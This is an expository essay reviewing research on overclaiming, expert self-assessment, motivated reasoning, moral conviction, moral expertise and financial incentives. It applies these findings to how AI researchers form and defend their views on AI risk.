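In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied overclaiming, which is claiming to know something one cannot know. A hundred people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve of the terms were real, such as inflation and home equity. The researchers had made up the other three, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", so any claim to know them was false.

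People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In another experiment, the link remained even after people were warned that some terms were fictitious. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* quotes Atir as saying that judging one's own knowledge may not be simple, particularly for people who believe they know a lot.

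Those results are correlations, so the team also tried to change participants' sense of their own expertise. Some participants took an easy geography quiz, which left them thinking they knew a lot about geography. They then claimed to recognise more nonexistent places than other participants did. According to The Psychologist, merely feeling like an expert makes people more likely to think they recognise an ambiguous cue.

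In one of the experiments, people who thought highly of their knowledge of biology overclaimed in biology, but the effect did not spread to everything else. If that is generally true, an AI researcher's sense of expertise should lead her to overclaim about whatever she regards as part of AI. She might be less ready to admit ignorance of AI regulation if she thinks of it as "AI governance", a branch of her own subject, than if she thinks of it as politics.

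The participants in these experiments were ordinary people with a good or bad opinion of themselves, whereas a specialist usually has real knowledge as well. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, found that true experts are less likely to overclaim and self-perceived experts are more likely to. Real expertise also protected people more against overclaiming when they thought highly of their own expertise. The results confirm the link between self-perception and overclaiming, but they correct a common summary of the first paper, that experts are especially prone to claim false knowledge.

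In Field's survey, AI researchers rated their own familiarity with technical terms, a task close to the one Atir's team used. Some of the 37% who said they knew at least a little about instrumental convergence may have claimed knowledge they didn't have. If so, even fewer researchers know the arguments about catastrophe than the survey suggests. Adding a few invented terms to the list would show how many researchers claim to know terms they don't.

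### Overrating one's own explanations

In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil studied a different failure of self-knowledge, in which people think they can explain something until they try. Participants rated how well they could explain various topics, and later wrote out full explanations and rated themselves again. The drop in a person's rating measures how far she had overrated herself.

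People with more expertise were more confident that they could explain a topic, and were surprised when they tried to write the explanation. Those with more education judged themselves accurately on topics familiar from everyday life but overrated themselves on topics from the subject they had studied at college. A third experiment showed that they did so because they remembered having once understood the subject and didn't notice how much detail they had forgotten.

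This resembles a senior researcher who studied an argument about AI risk ten years ago, reached a conclusion and has repeated it ever since. She may feel she could reconstruct the argument at any time. This could happen as easily to someone who rejected the case for worry in 2014 as to someone who accepted it. To remedy it, she only has to write out the argument in full for a reader who doesn't already agree. The sceptics and worried experts in the adversarial collaboration did something similar when they summarised each other's positions. Their estimates hardly moved, so faded memory probably doesn't explain why the two groups disagreed.

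These experiments defined expertise as having majored in a subject at college. Someone who studied economics and then worked as a nurse has had many years to forget it, whereas an active researcher uses at least part of her knowledge every week. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments independently with working specialists. That alone calls for caution, because only about half the social and behavioural science findings that other teams have retested hold up, and the typical effect is less than half as large as first reported.

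### Does feeling expert close people's minds?

Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015), in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, proposed that society allows experts to be dogmatic because they are presumed to have earned that right. They predicted that people who come to feel expert would therefore become less open to other views. They called this the earned dogmatism effect and reported support for it in six experiments.

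Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes one such study. Fifty people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, took either an easy or a difficult general knowledge quiz. The easy quiz included naming the country that gave the United States the Statue of Liberty, and the difficult one included naming the composer Chopin's nationality. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements about their own openness to other opinions, and those who had taken the easy quiz rated themselves as less open-minded.

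The experiments were small. Goldhill, in *Science says those who think they are experts are more likely to be closed-minded*, reports 272 participants in total, or about 45 per experiment. With 25 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large for the effect of a quiz that takes a few minutes. As a result, small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Later direct replications produced the effect with only some of the methods for making people feel expert. The evidence for the general claim that feeling expert makes people closed-minded is therefore weak.

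The experiments relied on participants' descriptions of themselves. After a quiz, participants said they were somewhat less inclined to listen, but the experiments did not test whether they would refuse to read an opposing argument. When two of the researchers took questions on Reddit, as Open-Minded_Experts (2015), in *Science AMA Series*, a reader asked why they had not tested behaviour. Erika Price answered that they had used a questionnaire because it was quick and had predicted related outcomes in earlier work, and that good behavioural measures were hard to find for large online studies.

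Price and her colleague Chase Wilson did not think closed-mindedness was always a fault. Experts may stop listening because they have heard every counterargument before, and they are more likely than other people to be right. LeCun and Yudkowsky could each dismiss a newcomer's objections on these grounds with some justification, but they can't both be justified in dismissing each other's. Price also recalled that Ottati, the lead author, had doubted the effect even after the first three studies supported it, which was sensible.

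### Numerate people and political data

Another idea is that skilled reasoners are better at fooling themselves. If that were true, AI researchers' mathematical ability would not protect them from believing what their friends believe, and could even make them more likely to do so. The main evidence for this idea came from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017).

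They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then a table of results from a fictional study. In one version the study was about a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were more likely to get worse. Of those who used it, 75% got better (223 of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 of 128). The cream can seem to work because the 223 users who got better far outnumber the 75 who got worse, and also outnumber the 107 non-users who got better. Other versions used the same numbers to show whether crime had fallen or risen in cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. Kahan and colleagues could make the correct answer please either liberals or conservatives by swapping the column headings.

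Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Numeracy helped a lot with the skin cream version, which 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly, but only 57% of that group answered the gun ban version correctly. Numeracy made people much better at finding the correct answer when it suited their politics, but helped little when it didn't. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people accept the easy wrong answer when they like it, and do the harder calculation when they don't.

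As a result, the highly numerate were more divided. Those whose politics matched the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not, compared with a gap of 25 points among less numerate people. The theory depends on the difference between these gaps, which was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the data were compatible with a difference anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

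#### The replications

Other teams have mostly failed to find that difference. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found that people read data in a way that suits their politics, but did not find that numerate people do so more. Kahan objected in an email to them, which appears in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that their study differed from his in the number and variety of its participants, and that calling it a failed replication was misleading. They accepted that the designs differed. Kahan's complaint was reasonable, since a small study can easily miss a real effect.

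Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) retested the original result in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. By their count, one independent team, in Australia, had reproduced it, six had failed and three had got mixed results. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many people as in the original study, and checked with one of that study's authors that the sample was suitable. They also registered their plan in advance and added four topics, including immigration and taxes.

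Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better, and numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. Kahan's theory predicts an interaction between the two, but the estimate was 0.002, which is practically zero. On gun control, the original topic, an answer that suited participants' politics raised accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by 2 points among the more numerate half, the reverse of the predicted pattern. Only about a fifth of the sample saw that topic, so the reversal may well be chance.

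The studies still support the finding that people of all levels of ability lean towards answers their side would like. The same studies don't support the claim that AI researchers are too clever to be swayed by loyalty to a camp, or the claim that cleverness makes them especially good at deceiving themselves. The second claim is more popular, and people have used it against both those who fear AI and those who don't.

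### Who counted as an expert

Many of these results circulate as findings about "experts", although the people in the experiments often had no special expertise.

| Study | People tested | What made someone an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock (2005) | 284 professionals | Work on politics or economics |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 43 IT professionals, 92 students | Working in the industry, or attending the university |
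| *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* | Ordinary adults | Their own opinion, or an easy quiz |
| *The Curse of Expertise* | People with more and less education | A college major |
| Ottati and colleagues | 272 ordinary adults | In one experiment, an easy quiz |
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 American adults | Nothing; numeracy stood in for skill |

Good evidence from working professionals, including the currency forecasters and auditors, shows that specialists are usually overconfident about their own subject unless they have had training or a long run of scored forecasts. It doesn't show that they do worse outside it. Tetlock's experts were about as accurate outside their specialties, and McKenzie's professionals gave wider ranges. The stronger claims, that expertise makes people dogmatic or leads them to claim false knowledge, come from studies of people who only felt knowledgeable, and the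 2024 work on true experts suggests the opposite.

None of these studies tested AI researchers, and nobody seems to have published a direct test in 2025 or 2026 of whether specialists in any field become less well calibrated outside it. LEAP could provide one, because its computer scientists, economists and policy specialists all give ranges for the same quantities. As the questions resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute could repeat McKenzie's experiment with real specialists and real forecasts by comparing how often computer scientists' and economists' ranges contain the true value on AI benchmarks and on employment.

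## Studies of moral certainty and moral expertise

A moral judgment such as "Nobody may build superintelligence" can't be scored against events the way a forecast can, but psychologists can study how people hold such judgments, how they treat those who disagree, and whether training in ethics makes moral judgments more stable.

### From opinion to moral conviction

One resident might oppose a new data centre because she dislikes the noise, another because the planning rules forbid it, and a third because he thinks it is wrong to build the AI systems it would run. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, call these attitudes preferences, conventions and moral convictions, respectively. People accept that others have different preferences, and they think a convention, such as driving on the right, binds only where a group or an authority has adopted it.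 They believe their moral convictions rest on fundamental right and wrong and apply to everyone.

Linda Skitka measures moral conviction by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how far their feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions" and "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong". She doesn't decide in advance which issues are moral, because people disagree about this. Even abortion is not a moral issue according to 31% of Americans. Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers these questions, so it is unclear how many see the pace of AI development as a moral matter rather than a practical one.

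Moral conviction is different from certainty, and *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* measures them with separate questions. LeCun can be certain that an AI takeover is science fiction without thinking it immoral to disagree. An engineer can feel that working on a more powerful model is a serious moral issue and still not know whether to resign.

People with stronger convictions tend to see their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50 across 21 issues) and as valid in all cultures (0.44). But with correlations of this size, many people could still hold a strong conviction without seeing it as objectively true.

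Moral conviction may also distort how people read evidence. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) describes seven online experiments in France in which 3,570 participants evaluated research reports on discrimination in academic hiring. Those more committed to gender equality found the reports more convincing, and were also more likely to infer discrimination against women when the evidence contradicted it. If AI researchers are similar, someone who thinks that building superintelligence is a crime may overrate the evidence that it would be fatal, and someone who thinks that delay kills patients may underrate it. Each person's p(doom) would then be partly a result of the moral conclusion it is supposed to support.

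Decety and colleagues also report that people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, even when judging which of two images has more dots, tend to be more dogmatic about politics. They don't know whether strong convictions make people worse at judging their own accuracy, whether judging it poorly leads to rigid convictions, or whether something else causes both. They chose to focus on the harms of conviction, so their account of its effects is not balanced.

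### Disagreement, authority and means

People with a strong conviction on an issue prefer to keep their distance from those who disagree, in both China and the United States. In experiments, they sit farther from such people. They are also less willing to support politicians who would negotiate on the issue, and they bargain more aggressively in economic games when they think the other player disagrees with them.

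They are also harder for authorities to win over. In 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could choose whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. The strength of people's convictions about assisted suicide was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court. In another study, participants read about a legal decision and received a pen to fill in a questionnaire. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision went against their convictions. *Moral and religious convictions* calls this independence from authorities and peers the most robustly replicated effect in Skitka's research programme.

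One experiment tested whether people with strong convictions care how a result comes about. Participants read about a defendant who they believed was guilty, believed was innocent, or weren't sure about. In some versions the state executed him after a fair trial, and in others vigilantes killed him before any trial. Participants who were unsure of his guilt thought his death was fairer if it followed a trial. For those who were sure he was guilty or innocent, the trial made no difference to how fair they thought his death was.

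Skitka and colleagues conclude that people tolerate "nearly any means, including lying and violence" to reach a morally preferred end. This experiment can't support so broad a conclusion, because someone can think a murderer got what he deserved without approving of the people who lynched him. A person can also have a very strong conviction and still reject some means of acting on it, as Yudkowsky does when he calls violence by individuals wrong as well as useless.

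Most of these findings are correlations, but Alam and Rai (2025), in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, ran experiments. They told 528 Americans that the police had punished a man named John with a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service for a disruptive but peaceful protest. Half heard that he had protested against government corruption, and the rest that he had protested against laws banning animal cruelty. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the legitimacy of the police at 3.15 when John had protested against corruption and 4.50 when he had protested against the animal cruelty laws. Their willingness to comply with the same police in future was 4.78 in the corruption group and 5.49 in the animal cruelty group.

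The two stories also differed in whether the crowd in the park supported John, which could explain some of the gap, but a later experiment that addressed possible confounds produced the same pattern. In another experiment, Alam and Rai varied whether the police had a reputation for fair procedures, which did not predict willingness to obey. Participants only said what they would do, and people often obey laws they complain about. Even so, a government that wanted to pause AI training would need the cooperation of engineers who think a pause is wrong, and giving them a fair hearing might help less than the government expected.

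### When moral claims look like facts

In *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008), Princeton psychologists Goodwin and Darley asked students whether moral statements were true, false or a matter of opinion. In a second experiment, they asked other students whether there could be a correct answer. The table gives the results for six of the statements.

| Statement | Mean agreement (1 to 6) | Said it was true | Said there could be a correct answer |
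|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.77 | 61% | 83% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.86 | 54% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 5.42 | 36% | 51% |
| Stem cell research is permissible | 4.58 | 2% | 24% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 4.36 | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion is permissible | 4.12 | 2% | 22% |

The students mostly agreed that stem cell research was permissible, but hardly any would call that statement true. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment were consistent objectivists or relativists, meaning that they classified all eight moral statements the same way.

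Goodwin and Darley then told each student that someone disagreed with a statement the student felt strongly about, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken. They combined these answers with the earlier ones into an objectivity scale from 1 to 3. Facts scored 2.91, moral statements 2.56, social conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. Moral statements scored close to facts partly because the researchers chose ones that the student strongly accepted or rejected.

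Goodwin and Darley's later paper, *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*, found that people see a moral belief as more objective when they think others share it, as with the condemnation of bank robbery, than when they think others disagree, as with abortion. It also found that people treat condemnations as more objective than praise. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that relying on consensus can be reasonable, because agreement is some evidence that a claim is universally true.

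An extreme moral position lacks such consensus, so these findings suggest it should feel like an opinion to those who hold it. But people may count only the views of those whose judgment they respect, so a position that most of the world rejects can seem obvious in an office where colleagues share it.

### Asking people to explain a policy

People who are too sure of their position on a policy might become less sure if asked to explain how the policy would work. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 198 Americans and six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. As in Fisher and Keil's study, participants rated their own understanding before and after writing an explanation. Each participant explained how two of the policies work. Their average rating fell from 3.82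 to 3.45 out of 7.

Their positions also became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale, so it could range from 0 to 3. Among the 87 participants who gave their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. This is a small change, equivalent to about one person in eight moving one point towards the middle.

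In the second experiment, 47 people explained how policies work and 65 listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. People who explained the policies became more moderate and people who listed reasons did not, although the difference between the groups was only borderline significant. In the third experiment, 92 participants could give a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the issue. Among those with the strongest views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can give reasons by citing values or hearsay, but have to confront their ignorance when they try to describe a mechanism.

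This became a popular remedy for extremism, but replications have not supported it. Crawford and Ruscio published three preregistered replications in 2021. Two repeated the second experiment, with 306 and 405 participants, and one repeated the third, with 343. Participants again felt that they understood less after explaining, but none of the key effects on their positions or donations was statistically significant. FORRT's replication database entry, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists one other attempt, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024). That attempt also failed, and participants held more extreme positions when they had set out their understanding of the policy.

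People can evidently discover that they don't know how a policy works and still support it just as strongly, perhaps because their support rests on values. Yudkowsky could still usefully write out how states would detect a hidden data centre and what would follow an airstrike, and Andreessen could write out how many deaths a year's delay would cause and how. The exercise might expose gaps in either man's argument, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to soften anyone's verdict.

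### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Moral philosophers spend their careers comparing cases and testing principles, so one might expect irrelevant details to sway their judgments less than other people's. Defenders of philosophical method have relied on this expectation. Tobia and his co-authors point out that it requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better.

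In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which people read moral cases affects their judgments. They studied more than 300 philosophers and larger groups of other academics and non-academics. Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. Participants judged both actions, but some read about the push first and others read about the switch first.

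People who had just considered the push were more likely to condemn turning the trolley as well, though the order of the cases ought not to matter. The effect was about as large among the philosophers as among everyone else. The order also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means.

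The philosophers may have answered too quickly, so in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. They also added a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200, and the other has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The alternative wording describes the certain outcome as 400 deaths instead. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 72% of participants chose the certain outcome when the wording described lives saved, but only 22% did when it described deaths.

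Wording and order substantially affected philosophers' judgments in 2015 too, and philosophers were no less prone to these effects than other academics. Waiting before answering did not reduce the effects. An earlier draft, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, reports that philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues in question did no better. This is worrying for debates about AI, where one person describes a 90% chance that humanity survives and flourishes and another a 10% chance that everyone dies.

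These experiments used hard cases, on which many people could go either way. Nobody has shown that changing the order of cases would lead a philosopher to approve of slavery. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists on five biases in 2022 and found that they had a slight advantage over laypeople on some. Training may therefore help a little, but much less than one would hope if others are supposed to follow ethicists' judgment.

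Philosophers also disagree about which moral theory is right. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers questioned 1,785 philosophers. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which judges acts by duties and rights, 31% towards consequentialism, which judges them by their results, and 37% towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. If only one of these theories is true, most philosophers favour a wrong one. They agreed more about particular cases. For example, 63% favoured diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and 13% opposed it. The survey covered every specialty, so ethicists alone might answer differently.

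### Whether anyone is a moral expert

Some moral opinions may be better than others despite the disagreement. In his 1972 paper *Moral Experts*, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who knows the moral concepts and arguments, gathers the relevant facts and has plenty of time to think should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without that knowledge, information or time. He thought moral philosophers had an advantage over most people because they are trained in argument and paid to think about such questions, though others could reach sound conclusions too.

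The order in which philosophers saw trolley cases affected both their judgments about the cases and the principles they accepted. The effect on judgments only slightly weakens this argument, because Singer distrusts quick intuitions about such cases and prefers to reason from principles. The effect on principles is therefore a bigger problem for him. Skill in argument may also help someone defend a mistaken verdict, although the failed replications of Kahan's work on numeracy are a reason not to assume that clever people do this more than others.

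Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), starts by contrasting ethics with subjects like weather forecasting, where we can identify a good forecaster from her record without knowing any meteorology. To check whether someone is reliable about ethics, we would have to compare her verdicts with the right ones, which we can identify only by using our own moral judgment. A consequentialist will therefore tend to conclude that the best moral judges are consequentialists.

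McGrath also concludes that if someone rejects my view on a controversial moral question, and I have no independent reason to think she is more likely to be mistaken than I am, then I don't know that I am right. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, challenges her claim that people are in no position to trust their own moral judgment over their opponents'. Sometimes people do seem to be in that position, for example when an opponent has the facts wrong or has a financial interest in the answer. But both sides of the AI debate accuse each other of ignorance and bias, and a person who looks for these faults only in her opponents won't notice if she has them too.

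In the interview *Are there moral experts*, McGrath distinguishes pure from impure moral deference. Impure deference means taking someone's word on a moral question because she knows more of the facts. A legislator might accept an engineer's view that releasing a model would be wrong because the engineer has seen how it behaves. Pure deference means taking her word about right and wrong when both people already know the same facts. The distinction helps show where McGrath and Singer disagree, since Singer's argument is persuasive for impure deference and McGrath's objection is mainly a problem for pure deference. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference makes us uneasy because we are usually deferring to someone no better placed to judge than we are. On that account, an AI researcher can still deserve deference about what a model would do, but her technical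 knowledge doesn't make her a better judge of how much risk a company may impose on strangers.

She also doesn't get the quick feedback on her moral judgments that she gets on her technical predictions. Suppose she decides that states should risk nuclear war to enforce a ban on superintelligence. If they enforce the ban and no war follows, she will learn something about deterrence, but not whether it was right to take the risk. Her technical successes therefore give her no reason to trust her moral instincts.

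Moral judgments can be tested even if the right answer is unknown. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, for example, showed that philosophers' answers to the trolley problem were unstable. A researcher could judge the same gamble on two days, once described as a chance of survival and once as a chance of extinction, and see whether her verdict changes. She could also check the factual claims it depends on. If the verdict fails either test, she should be less sure of it. Passing is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because a consistent fanatic would also pass.

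### Conviction and reform

Doubt can also lead people to give up correct moral views. If Benjamin Lay had reasoned as McGrath recommends, he might have decided that he didn't know slaveholding was wrong, since so many respectable Quakers disagreed with him. People with strong convictions are hard to persuade because they are independent of peers and authorities, but a reformer needs that independence when nearly everyone around him is wrong.

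Conviction also makes people more likely to act. *Social movements and collective behavior* cites a meta-analysis of 36 studies (24,708 participants) in which moral conviction or a sense of obligation had a correlation of 0.36 with taking part in protests. Skitka and colleagues report that conviction predicts voting and activism equally well on the political left and right. Decety and colleagues emphasize conviction's dark side but accept that it can inspire social progress.

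However, people remember the reformers who turned out to be right. The Americans who campaigned to ban alcohol were just as convinced they were right, but the country repealed Prohibition in 1933, after thirteen years.

The AI debate also differs from Lay's dispute with his neighbours, who could see people being bought and sold but disagreed with him about whether it was wrong. Yudkowsky and his critics mostly agree that human extinction would be terrible, but disagree about whether it is coming. Lay is therefore a good precedent for holding on to an unpopular value, but a much weaker one for refusing to revise a forecast.

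## Evidence on incentives, self-selection and group discussion

Someone may refuse to revise a forecast because changing it would cost her money, or because everyone she works with agrees with it. She may also have chosen to work with those people because she already agreed with them. Critics on both sides of the AI debate usually don't separate these explanations when they say that companies pay their staff to be optimistic or that safety researchers live in a bubble.

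### Judging a lawsuit from one side

People's interests can change their honest judgments as well as what they say in public. Much of the evidence comes from bargaining experiments, which Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*. Participants read the file of a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and another played the driver. Before negotiating, each privately wrote down what settlement they thought was fair and guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for a close guess.

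The motorcyclists considered a higher sum fair and expected a higher award than the drivers did, although everyone had read the same file and roles were assigned at random. They can't just have been posturing, because an inflated guess could cost them the bonus. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Those who already knew their role apparently gave more weight to whatever helped their side as they read. In another experiment, having participants list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

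Babcock and Loewenstein also describe pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards compared local salaries with those in similar districts. The unions tended to pick better-paid districts than the boards did. People who forecast the effects of AI have even more freedom to choose their comparisons. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company may find it natural to compare AI with electricity, while someone whose job is to warn about AI may compare it with nuclear weapons.

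If the result about roles also applies to AI researchers, those who study the arguments about extinction before choosing an employer should judge them more fairly than those who first read them after taking the job. The remedy may not carry over as easily. Participants in the adversarial collaboration learned to summarise the other side's case but hardly changed their own views, which they had held for years, whereas the bargainers had played their roles for about an hour.

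### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding affects research findings. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two thirds of company-funded ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. Their estimate for harms was too imprecise to show whether funding made a difference.

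The company-funded studies did no worse on the usual checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, and they were better at concealing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told the University of Sydney (2017) that the funding biases results and conclusions. According to the review, sponsors can influence a study through how they frame its question or design it. A company could, for example, test its drug against a weak rival and do everything else properly. Part of the gap may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

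*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) applies this evidence to research on language technology. It points out that a company can gain from too much certainty, which makes its findings look credible, and from too much doubt, which can protect its business. For example, a company may benefit from saying that nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous, even if that is a fair summary of the science.

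Readers can take a writer's interests into account only if they know about them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article on AI policy by seventeen people and found that five of them had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* calls the lack of disclosure a red flag because the article called for more evidence before governments committed to strict rules. The ties may not have changed what the five wrote, but a legislator reading the article had no reason to ask whether they did.

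Cochrane compared the conclusions of many drug studies according to who paid for them, but nobody seems to have done the same for studies of AI risk. That comparison would be harder, because a p(doom) rests mostly on judgment, whereas researchers running a drug trial can count the patients who recover.

### Shares, visas, grants and reputations

Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and a government pause on frontier development would probably make those shares less valuable. At OpenAI, shares also gave former employees a reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing staff had to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even from admitting that the ban existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose shares they had already earned, which were probably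 worth millions of dollars.

In a reply that appears in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. He added that the provision should never have been in the documents and that he hadn't known about it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI released most former employees from the ban and promised not to cancel their vested equity.

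The ban restricted what people said and may not have changed what they believed, but it makes the public record a poor guide to their beliefs. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that the ban silenced hundreds of former employees, few of whom had publicly confirmed their release from it. Because the ban was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was content or afraid of losing her shares. We don't know how many of those who kept quiet were worried about extinction rather than something else, such as how OpenAI treated its staff.

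Current employees risk their jobs if they act on their worries. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for some months. The pledge would take effect only if enough people at every leading company signed it. The paper lists the likely obstacles, including lost income and damaged careers. Researchers on H-1B visas, which tie foreign workers to a US employer, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. About two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied abroad, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents.

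The proposal also includes a warning against the common inference that the danger must be small because the people who know AI best keep building it. A researcher may think the danger is large but that resigning alone would achieve nothing, so her staying in the job is weak evidence of what she believes. A conditional pledge would be a better test of her beliefs, because she would have to stop only if many others did too, although she might still refuse to sign for fear of losing her visa.

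People who warn about AI have interests too. A safety group may find it hard to raise money if donors stop believing in the danger, and a frightening forecast can bring its author readers and invitations. Nate Soares wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard study, with one co-author. He was also the event's speaker and a co-author of the book it was promoting. The paper states this openly, but it is still a conflict of interest. No study seems to have measured how much grants or attention affect anyone's p(doom). The sums are probably smaller than those at the AI companies, but standing among friends and colleagues can matter as much as money.

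Pressure in universities seems to favour scepticism. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that academics avoid talking about an intelligence explosion for fear of losing funding, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described a culture in which people who don't criticise seem uninformed. At the leading companies, participants said that managers encouraged such discussions. The more sceptical participants suspected that companies exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors.

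That suspicion explains some company beliefs better than others. A company with shares to sell benefits when people think its AI will be extremely powerful, but much less, or not at all, when they think the AI will kill them.

### Opinions by employer

If people's interests shape their opinions, company researchers should differ from academics most on questions about companies. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report AI experts' answers by employer in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Pew surveyed the experts between August and October 2024.

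| Opinion | University experts | Private company experts |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence that the US government will regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 61% | 50% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 55% | 63% |

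The largest gap, 21 percentage points, is about companies' own conduct. Employees' interests could explain it, but employees may also have seen safeguards that outsiders haven't, and people who distrust companies may avoid working for them. Only about 210 of the experts worked for private companies, so the gaps of eight points are barely larger than chance might produce. Men and women differed far more than the two groups of employees did, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting a positive effect on the country.

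Researchers in the AI industry differed little from the British public on one question that affects AI companies' profits. Tech Brew reports that in the University College London survey, 25% of industry researchers would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the public. Most industry researchers therefore did not choose the answer that would have suited their employers best. Academics leaned towards requiring the creator's explicit permission.

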